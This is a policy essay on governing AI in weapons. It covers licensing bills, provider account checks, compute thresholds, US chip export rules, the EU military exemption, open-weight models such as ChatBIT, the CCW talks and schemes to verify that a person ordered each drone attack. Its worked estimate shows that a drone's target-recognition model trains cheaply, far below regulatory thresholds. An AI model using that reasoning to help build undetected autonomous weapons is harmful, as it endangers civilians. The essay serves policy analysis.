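The Ban Superintelligence Act would go further by requiring laboratories to get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, a term the department could redefine as the technology improved, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The department would also have complete access to developers' data centres. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted a separate federal power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies.

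A regulator with such powers could require developers to run tests like Anthropic's simulated drone strikes before each release. But it could hardly refuse a licence based on the results, because flight software has both civilian and military uses, and blocking every model that can write it would soon mean blocking every good programming model.

A licence's conditions would matter more. They could require every company to look for weapons work, keep records for a set period and report its findings to the government in confidence, including the figures on searches and bans that Anthropic left out of its misuse report.

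Licensing would not reach people who already have a copy of an open-weight model, makers of small recognition programs who never used a large model, or developers outside the country who don't want to sell there. It would also be slow. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic's September tests of models as weapons programmers were out of date within weeks.

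None of these bills would require customers to hold a licence, but legislators could add that requirement, as many countries do for people who buy explosives. A user would then need a licence before a model helped with, say, software that guides an aircraft onto a target. The provider would first have to recognise that the request needs a licence, which its filters already do unreliably. American law already requires companies that make weapons to register with the State Department. Someone with an undeclared weapon has presumably not registered and would not apply for a licence either.

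Licensing users might still help after the fact. If investigators found an unlicensed person training software to recognise enemy vehicles and order a detonation, they would need to prove only that he did it without permission, not what he meant to do with it. But thousands of students and makers of farm robots would have to learn which work required a licence, and some would give up harmless projects to avoid breaking the rules.

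### Checks by model providers

Model providers already control access in several ways, even without licensing. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring some organisations to provide a government identity document before using its most advanced models through its programming interface. Anthropic does not offer its models in countries such as China and Russia, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than half owned by firms based in those countries. Both companies also use filters that automatically block some requests.

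Companies set these rules and can change them, as OpenAI did when it dropped its ban on military use. Governments could make some of the rules compulsory. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The Biden administration left office without adopting the proposal.

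Regional limits did not keep out the users in Anthropic's six weapons cases, all of which came from countries where the company does not sell access. The limits do make enforcement easier, because a provider can close an account simply for being used from Moscow, whereas with a customer in Lyon it has to decide whether his tracking code is for a weapon. They do this only in a few countries, which may partly explain why nobody has published a comparable case from Europe.

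Identity checks are easier to judge in the chip trade, where sellers have more experience of them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated the checks that an American exporter could make on its buyers. They rated enhanced customer checks, in which software searches corporate filings for hidden links to forbidden companies, "medium" for effectiveness. They rated comparing a buyer's stated purpose with its line of business "low". In their view, the enhanced checks can be used to screen buyers before a sale but not to monitor them afterwards.

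A model provider is better placed than a chip exporter to monitor its customers, because it can see what they do every day, but it is worse placed to check who they are. Corporate filings reveal something about a trading firm in Hong Kong, but very little about a freelance programmer. A check on the Russian drone developers might have shown only that they were programmers.

A law requiring automatic blocking would have to define what to block, and its effect would depend mostly on that definition. "Help with weapons" is too narrow if it covers only requests that mention weapons, and too broad if it covers navigation and object recognition. A more workable rule might name combinations, such as target recognition together with a detonation command, and require a person to review the account before the provider closed it. It should also require providers to publish how often they were wrong.

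Deciding what records providers must keep is harder. A provider that keeps none cannot help an investigator who comes a year later with a drone's serial number. Requiring providers to keep everything would preserve that evidence, but it would also mean storing the private work of a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong. Legislators could limit the requirement to accounts that a filter had flagged, which would lose some evidence but avoid most of the intrusion on privacy.

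Even good checks on model access would mostly catch users the provider had not approved. Governments buy the same models for their armed forces, and a provider that sells to a defence ministry has agreed to the weapons work in advance. If that ministry then fielded a self-targeting drone without announcing it, the provider's filters would not flag it, because the ministry would be an approved customer.

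### Monitoring large-scale computation

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out the best-known design for policing AI through the computers that train it. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training data, the settings and the order of the steps. An inspector could later check whether the recorded training would have produced the saved model. The scheme also requires tracking where the chips go, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of them.

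Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the wider case for governing AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but computing power requires physical hardware that takes up space and uses electricity. Governments can count that hardware and withhold it, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues also warned about privacy and the concentration of power, and suggested exempting small-scale computing from any scheme.

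Regulators turned the idea into compute thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A common data-centre chip, the Nvidia H100, can plausibly manage 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, 3,000 of them would need about 96 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. A project of that size fills a building, draws several megawatts and leaves purchase records.

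### A worked example

The software that recognises vehicles in a drone's camera picture is tiny by comparison, and the computation needed to train it is simple to estimate. Ultralytics publishes a widely used family of object detectors, and its page *YOLO26 vs YOLOv8* lists the small YOLOv8n model at 8.7 billion operations per image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image, because the computer first runs the model and then works backwards through it to find how to adjust each parameter, and the second step takes roughly twice as much computation as the first. COCO, a standard public collection of everyday photographs, has about 118,000 training images.

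The remaining input is how many times the model goes through the collection. MMYOLO's *Model Zoo and Benchmark*, the documentation of a toolkit for such detectors, lists 300 passes for several of them, and MMYOLO's *model zoo* lists 500 for YOLOv8-x, a much larger relative of YOLOv8n. With 300 passes, the total is

8.7 billion × 3 × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷,

or just under 10¹⁸ operations. The EU's threshold is about eleven million times higher. A gaming graphics card that performs 80 trillion operations a second would finish the sum in a little over three hours at full speed, and in practice perhaps in a day.

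Other assumptions change the answer without changing the conclusion:

| Training task | Operations | Times below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 300 passes | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 11 million |
| Small model, 500 passes | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5 million |
| Largest YOLO26 model, 500 passes | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 290,000 |
| Published small model, adapted with 5,000 images and 50 passes | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 billion |

The last row uses invented figures, but it is probably the closest to what a workshop does, because few people train a detector from scratch when they can download one that already recognises trucks. The newer small model, YOLO26n, needs only 5.5 billion operations per image and is more accurate than its predecessor, so the gap is widening.

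The threshold does not catch weapons whose AI is a recognition program of this kind, including drones that use terminal guidance, compare the ground with stored photographs, or dive at any fuel tank or truck they recognise. If the Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia carried what Ukrainian officials described, their software almost certainly fell below the threshold. The EU's threshold would also exclude them because it applies to general-purpose models, and a program that recognises only fuel tanks and trucks is not one.

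Lowering the threshold would not help. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing power needed for digital harms such as disinformation and voice-cloning fraud, and compared it with the amount needed for legitimate tasks such as object recognition for self-driving cars. Every legitimate task Puri examined needed more computing power than any of the harmful ones, so a threshold low enough to cover the harmful tasks would also cover all the legitimate ones. Puri did not study weapons, but a vision model for a drone and one for a delivery robot take the same computing power to train, so the objection is at least as strong for weapons.

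A threshold might cover the large models that help to build or plan something. The best programming models, such as those the Yemeni cell and the Russian freelancers used, come from developers with huge data centres. A state would also need such data centres to train its own general model from scratch for sifting intelligence and drafting attack plans. Even then, the regulator would learn only that the model exists and who made it, not what customers do with it. The EU's code of practice for the largest models (2025) asks developers to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but its list does not include conventional weapons.

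Research since Shavit has focused on the same large scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international agreements on AI, covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to other research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a scheme that would locate every sizeable cluster of AI chips in the world and confirm that each does only permitted work. The scheme would forbid large-scale training but allow running existing models, including a planning tool built on one.

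The same paper suggests that inspectors could review the data that developers use for training on monitored clusters. This would be the most useful part of the proposal for detecting weapons work, since labelled pictures of armoured vehicles would make the purpose obvious. But somebody who can train a model in a day on a gaming card has no reason to use a monitored cluster.

### What the United States has tried

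President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the American government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A week before that, the outgoing administration had announced a much bigger scheme in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. Exports of advanced chips to most countries would have needed licences, up to a quota for each country, while close allies were exempt. For the first time, exporters would also have needed a licence to send abroad the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. One official said the rule would counter the potential use of AI "in weapons systems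 and other military activities".

The control on weights had two large exceptions. It did not apply to open-weight models, or to a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, however much computation was used to train it. The second exception makes sense, because there is little point in guarding a model when the public can download an equally powerful one. It also meant that each new open-weight release would have freed some closed models from control.

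The control would have done little about any weapon described so far, because it was meant to stop a rival from obtaining a copy of the model. The users in Yemen, Russia and China had no copy of Claude and didn't need one, since they could send it requests like any other customer.

The scheme was never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the decision by arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

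On the same day, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on training AI models for foreign customers. Exporters of advanced chips, and Americans who help to train a model, may need a licence if they know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A targeting program for an infantry unit's drones serves neither purpose, although other rules might cover it.

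The formal repeal came 18 months later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the rule in force since 19 November 2026 removes the control on model weights and most of the rest of the 2025 scheme, and replaces them with a control on renting computing power. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from getting round the chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

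"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores about 16,000 on this measure, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them. The Orin NX found in a Russian cruise missile scores 1,256, so nearly 10,000 of them would fit under the limit. A customer just below the limit could train a model using 10²⁵ operations in about a year, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. At the same rate, the arithmetic for the small vision model would take about three seconds.

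### Checking where chips are

Rules about large clusters only work if somebody knows where the chips went. Avellar and Grunewald compared tracking methods that the United States could put in place within about a year. Inspectors can check serial numbers at a data centre against export records, which works well but takes a lot of staff. They can also ask a company to send back a randomly chosen chip within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald think owners could manage this, since data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 chips each year because of faults.

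The cheapest method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers with a signature that only that chip can produce, and the server times the reply. Signals cover about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the message and the answer have five each, and the chip cannot be more than

5 × 200 = 1,000 km

away. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore and never answers a server there quickly enough deserves a visit. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They concede that the method can be defeated and that it says nothing about a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, so they would combine it with inspections.

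The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's text allows for periodic audits as well as location signals, and gives the department up to a year to act. Rehman (2026) objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is fair, and the department could meet it by choosing random checks.

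The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member, apparently disagreed. Its representatives told Representative Bill Foster in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia later required foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking tool, which supports his account.

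In July, lawmakers moved to add this bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

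These measures may well slow China's development of large models, including any for its armed forces, but they do not affect the edge modules inside drones.

### The military exclusion in Europe

The EU has kept its AI Act, but the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Governments insisted on this exemption because defence is mainly a national responsibility in the EU, and they argued that humanitarian law was better suited to regulating weapons.

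The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, which clearly includes an undeclared AI weapon. A general model sold to the public stays within the Act even if soldiers also use it, so its developer still has to test it and report serious incidents, but the developer of the drone's own software does not. A contractor who admits that a program is for weapons is exempt from the Act, while one who calls it civilian has to follow the rules for civilian products, and a regulator doesn't learn that a weapon exists in either case.

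### Models that anyone can download

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a version of Llama, a model whose weights Meta had released. The tool was meant to gather intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibit military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised. Because the weights were public, Meta had little means of enforcing its terms and could not cut off access, as OpenAI could with the man with the talking rifle.

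It is less clear how much ChatBIT mattered. Its developers had adapted it with only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, very few for a language model, and nobody showed that any unit used it. It was a decision-support tool, not a weapon. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors, which weakened the argument that Llama's licence was meant to keep AI out of war.

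ChatBIT is also bad news for the hope that compute thresholds will catch planning tools. It started from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on about two trillion tokens, the fragments of words that such models read. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³.

That is more than sixty times below the EU's threshold, and the army's researchers did none of that work themselves. The trend is towards still smaller models. Puri examined more than 5,000 open language models and found that the size needed to reach a given score on standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year, though a high score does not guarantee that a model is useful.

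Chinese developers now release strong models of their own, so the army no longer needs Meta's. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. That October Reuters reported that about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle running on DeepSeek's model that could carry out combat support by itself. The tenders and the Norinco display establish interest and some development, but not what any unit has in service. DeepSeek's licence does not forbid military use.

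Releasing a model openly lets independent researchers examine it, spares small firms and poorer countries from depending on a few American companies, and lets a hospital keep its patients' records on its own machines. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that closing American models would mostly deprive allies and start-ups, because Chinese spies could steal the models anyway. A US government review that July found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended watching for signs that this had changed.

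Advocates of restriction reply that a release is permanent. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot ban a customer, add a filter or correct a mistake, as a provider can, and will not find out what people do with the model. Anthropic's simulated tests gave this argument some support, because the open-weight Kimi K3 was not far behind the best Claude models at dropping physical weights on a stationary target.

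Much of the disagreement is about what a weapon builder would do without open models. No government could now withdraw recognition software, because small detectors have been public for years, run on cheap computers and have many ordinary uses. Restricting large programming models could still delay a builder, who would have to use a commercial model, where somebody might notice him, or write more of the code himself. The delay would last only as long as open models lag behind commercial ones, and China would have to restrict its developers too, since the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

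A developer could also test how well a model does weapons work before publishing its weights, and delay release for a few months if it did much better than the models already public. Researchers and small firms would have a short wait, but policymakers and developers of drone defences would get some warning of what private users were about to have.

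## International rules and how compliance could be inspected

The EU leaves military AI to international humanitarian law, which has no rule specific to autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind people. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

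### What governments decided in Geneva

At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties gave the treaty's expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Governments will decide only after it is drafted whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations.

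Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. By about 2 a.m. the text no longer promised a treaty, but it still committed the parties to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the talks took place behind closed doors, so the account of who objected to what is weaker evidence than the wording the parties adopted.

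Russia's delegate had told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. He added that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how people control them. The United States wanted the group to spell out how existing law applies, and preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. China welcomed further rules in general terms without saying whether they should be binding. India asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. Turkey said the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

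Russia and the United States are right that the existing rules apply whether a person or a program selects the target. An army may not attack civilians in either case, and a government that ignores this rule might ignore a new one too. Austria answered that without common rules, each state will interpret the law in its own way. Common rules matter for undeclared weapons because, under the general rules, an accuser usually has to prove that a particular attack was unlawful, whereas a specific rule could make it a breach to field a certain weapon or to hide one.

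### What the wording would let an inspector check

The new drafting starts from the report the expert group adopted in September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a story from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post account of how American and Russian diplomats cut that text on the last day. They removed requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up.

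The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people. Austria supported part of the story on the record, complaining that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the surviving text good enough to start negotiations.

Of the deleted requirements, the review of targets would have been the easiest to inspect, because a person either approved a target or did not, and an inspector can look for evidence of the approval. The surviving text refers to "control and human judgment". Turkey put on record that it does not read this as requiring constant direct human control. Evidence of judgement is much harder to find, especially if a commander exercised it the day before by choosing an area on a map.

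American policy has the same difficulty. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but weapons whose operators select the targets are generally exempt from this review.

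The meaning of "select" is therefore important, and Gubrud and Altmann complained in 2013 that the directive left it unclear. The directive defined selection as determining that an individual target, or a "specific group of targets", is to be attacked. They asked whether the operator had to move a cursor over the target, or could simply say "Go" if only one group was in view. Thirteen years later the UN experts also used the phrase "specific group of targets", and their chair had to explain it before they could adopt the text. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. By late September, according to Tan, the government had not published a new version.

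Delegates have also disputed whether the definition should include the word "lethal", according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. A more serious problem for inspectors is that the September text defines these weapons by what they can do. Inspectors can hardly rule out a hidden mode in which a weapon selects its own targets, so a ban on that capability would be close to uncheckable. A rule about how people use a weapon would at least leave something to examine afterwards.

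An investigator who has only a recovered drone could check some rules more easily than others. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. They could not target civilian objects, even ones an army was using. Under such a rule, a drone programmed to dive at propane tanks, like the one Ukrainian officials described at Zaporizhzhia, would be illegal because of its target list if it counted as autonomous. A prosecutor would not need to know what its operators intended.

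### Why factory inspections work poorly

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear promises largely by bookkeeping. At a plant that handles plutonium, they calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If a plant started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg, sent out 30 kg and now holds 109 kg, then 1 kg is missing. The operator would have to explain the gap, because the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kg as roughly enough for a first bomb. This accounting works because plutonium is rare, comes from a few recognisable kinds of plant and cannot be copied.

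Inspectors cannot usefully count copies of recognition software, because it can be copied any number of times. They could count edge modules instead, but most of those go into robots and cameras. Inspecting factories would also reveal little, since a workshop that assembles piloted drones may look exactly like one that assembles self-targeting ones. Even if an army let inspectors read a drone's program and they found nothing wrong, the army could upload a different version after they left. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) therefore rules out advance checks of this kind.

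Altmann noted that a ban on all armed drones would be much easier to inspect, because bomb bays and mounting points under the wings are visible from outside. These features are found on large military aircraft, though, and a hobbyist's quadcopter has none until somebody arms it. Around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up, so he wanted a rule that leaves piloted drones legal and still lets inspectors catch autonomous attacks.

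### Proving that a person gave the order

His solution, which he and Gubrud first outlined in 2013, is to inspect attacks instead of weapons. A treaty would require a responsible person to order every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and the army would have to be able to prove it. The scheme works like this:

1. During each attack, the control station records the video and data the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander.
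2. A program converts the record into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash and the time.
3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot, and the stored hash shows that the two machines were in contact.
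4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. The army keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack, either at random or because it has doubts. It computes the hash again and checks that the two match.

Changing a single bit of the record would produce a completely different hash. The widely used SHA-256 function always gives 64 characters, however long the input, and the number of possible results is

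2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷,

so an altered record has practically no chance of matching by luck. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record, either. A spy who stole the organisation's whole database would learn almost nothing about the attacks, and the hashes of a million of them would take up only 32 megabytes.

Altmann argues that the extra cost would be negligible because armies already record their remote attacks. This is plausible for a large drone that costs millions and returns after each mission. It is doubtful for quadcopters that armies use up by the thousand, since the 2013 version would require the army to register every weapon and let inspectors visit its glass box. A drone that explodes on impact would also have to send its data back just before the strike. Jamming often cuts the link then, which is the main reason armies want terminal guidance. Even a pilot who had properly marked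 a truck could therefore have an incomplete record.

A matching hash proves that nobody altered the record after the box sealed it, but the record could already have been false. Altmann acknowledged that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically, and the scheme remains a concept that no army has adopted.

### Inspecting only part of the weapon

In *AI Verification* (2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt was more hopeful about inspecting weapons directly. He pointed out that inspectors need not see all of a drone's subsystems, which include navigation, communications and weapons release.

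Governments would first agree which of a drone's subsystems AI must not control. These would become "verification zones", open to inspectors. The rest of the drone would stay closed, and inspectors would assume that it contained AI. They would trace where the weapons-release system gets its orders. The drone would pass if orders could come only from an open part connected to a person, and fail if any could come from a closed part, since AI could be giving them. A small program at the boundary between the closed and open parts could enforce this, for example by letting a navigation AI pass on coordinates but never an instruction to fire.

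Inspectors who were not allowed to read any code could check for AI chips instead. If the weapons-release system has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt called this method blunt and suggested it as a first pass. He conceded that ordinary processors may be enough to run AI on small drones.

An inspection shows only the drone's condition that day, so Mittelsteadt proposed two ways to monitor it afterwards. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one on their next visit, or a device on the drone could broadcast the hash regularly. They could also attach a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic signals computers give off as they run. The sensor would learn the drone's normal pattern and alert inspectors to any change, without revealing the code. He cited research funded by the US military that detected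 malicious software this way more than 99% of the time.

The hash changes just as much when a programmer corrects a spelling mistake as when she adds a self-targeting mode. An army at war updates its drones constantly, so inspectors would have to approve each version or accept that the hash was no longer useful. The listening sensor has a similar weakness, because a legitimate update would also change the pattern it detects. That pattern also changes as chips age, and radar jammers and power lines add noise. Detecting malware on a known machine is much easier than monitoring a drone over a battlefield.

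CSET's ideas about zones and chips both suit an expensive aircraft with separate computers for separate jobs. But Ukraine's radio specialist first described the self-guided Molniyas as carrying a camera and a computer. If one board steers the drone, recognises the target and triggers the dive, there may be no boundary where a checkpoint could go.

### Who would be caught

How well these methods work depends mostly on who is being inspected.

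| | State that wants to prove it complies | State that hides a capability | Group outside any treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Can refute a false accusation | Would leave illegal attacks out of the log | Keeps none |
| Inspection of zones and chips | Can clear large weapons, but few small ones | Would show inspectors only its legal weapons | Admits no inspectors |
| Code hashes | Can show that approved code is unchanged, until the next update | Hashes cover only the weapons it declared | Has no approved code |
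| Emission sensors | Could reassure others between visits, if they work in the field | Sensors sit only on the weapons it declared | Would not fit them |

Random checks are good at finding carelessness. Suppose that 1% of a state's logged attacks lacked a proper human order. If inspectors asked for 300 records at random, the chance of finding at least one bad one would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

But this assumes that the bad attacks are in the log. A government that used an undeclared self-targeting drone would have no reason to log the attack, and no sample of the log, however large, would reveal it. Someone outside the government would have to notice the strike and ask for its record. Altmann would look for much the same signs of autonomy as Kallenborn, and would also collect witness statements and search the internet. So against a dishonest state, the records are useful mainly in combination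 with the wreckage and testimony that investigators already rely on. A government that cannot produce a record for a known strike would find it harder to deny using a self-targeting weapon.

Mittelsteadt used a test from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought verification was good enough if it exposed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. That standard is sensible for nuclear missiles but less satisfactory here, because a few dozen hidden drones could kill many people at a bus station without changing the course of a war. A treaty that kept rival armies from gaining an advantage might therefore do very little to protect civilians from such attacks.

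None of the four methods can reach armed groups and workshops outside a treaty. To deal with them, Gubrud and Altmann would require each member state to make autonomous weapons a crime on its territory and to penalise anyone who builds them. This would give the police in a member state grounds to raid a workshop, but it would have no effect in northern Yemen.

### Whether states would open their weapons

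The usual objection to these proposals is that no army will let foreigners examine its weapon software. Turkey's statement about source code supports this objection, and an American government commission concluded that arms control for AI weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". Gubrud and Altmann accept the objection to software inspection, and it largely explains their design.

Their reply is that a state could hand over hashes without opening anything. It would keep the records and reveal a particular one only when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which Altmann thought might take months but probably not much more than a year. Mittelsteadt replies that engineers who know which zones are open to inspection can keep their secrets out of them. He admits that current weapons are not built that way, so this would take years of redesign.

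There is some historical support for the reply. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its soil for decades, then agreed in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to let American inspectors monitor the gate of a missile factory. But the inspectors could tell a great deal from the size of what came out, and both sides wanted the treaty. Altmann concedes that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. By Løvold's account, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" in the November talks, long before anyone had reached the subject of inspection.

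Armies also have a reason to refuse that has little to do with technical secrets. The record that proves a person approved the target also shows what that person could see. If the video showed children beside the truck, the army would be keeping evidence against its own operator and commander. The records are valuable because they might establish what the people behind an attack knew, and a defence ministry's lawyers might advise against keeping them for the same reason.

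### Disclosure and investigation without full inspection

Governments have often banned weapons without providing for inspections. Gubrud and Altmann list expanding bullets, blinding lasers, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and note that states regularly respect these bans. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to uphold, because armies lost little by giving up the weapons on that list, while a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio is much more useful to them.

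The landmine ban is a closer model. Member states must report their stocks and destruction programmes, and can ask one another for explanations. Researchers from non-governmental groups also publish their own findings every year, and Gubrud and Altmann regard this monitoring as the treaty's verification system in practice. A mine is easier to document than a mode in a drone's software, but mandatory reporting would change what an accuser has to prove. States can now lawfully stay silent about self-targeting modes. If they had to declare these modes and the kinds of target they attack, investigators who recovered a working module would only have to show that the declaration was false. They would not have to establish who or what chose the target on a particular day, which is harder.

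A treaty could also require armies to keep records of attacks for a fixed period and let investigators draw conclusions from missing records. Some of this could start without a treaty. Altmann suggested that a trusted intermediary might hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure, and the United States has supported voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons. A falsely accused government would benefit immediately. If the Kargu-2 crews in Libya had kept sealed records and been willing to show them, they could have settled that argument years ago.

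Chemical weapons provide the best precedent for investigations after suspected use. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has been able to send experts at the request of any member state. In 2013 they examined the attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, within days, and found clear evidence that rockets had delivered the nerve agent sarin. Their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets. A later body with the power to name culprits closed in 2017, after Russia vetoed its renewal.

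Experts on AI weapons would start with less evidence than experts on chemical weapons. Sarin leaves traces in a victim's blood, but nothing in a victim's body shows whether a person or a program chose him. The experts would need quick access to the drone's memory, the launching side's records, or both, ideally with neutral specialists present when the memory module is opened. Access to the memory would have been feasible in a case like Zaporizhzhia, because Ukraine held the wreckage and wanted the world to see it.

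Investigators would have more difficulty if the state hiding the AI also held the wreckage. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first quarter-century, partly because a failed search would have embarrassed the accuser. A similar power for AI weapons might also go unused. A standing team of experts could be set up without the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, asked the Secretary-General to set up the mechanism for investigating alleged chemical weapons use. A majority there could ask for one covering autonomous weapons, but it could not oblige a government to let the team in.
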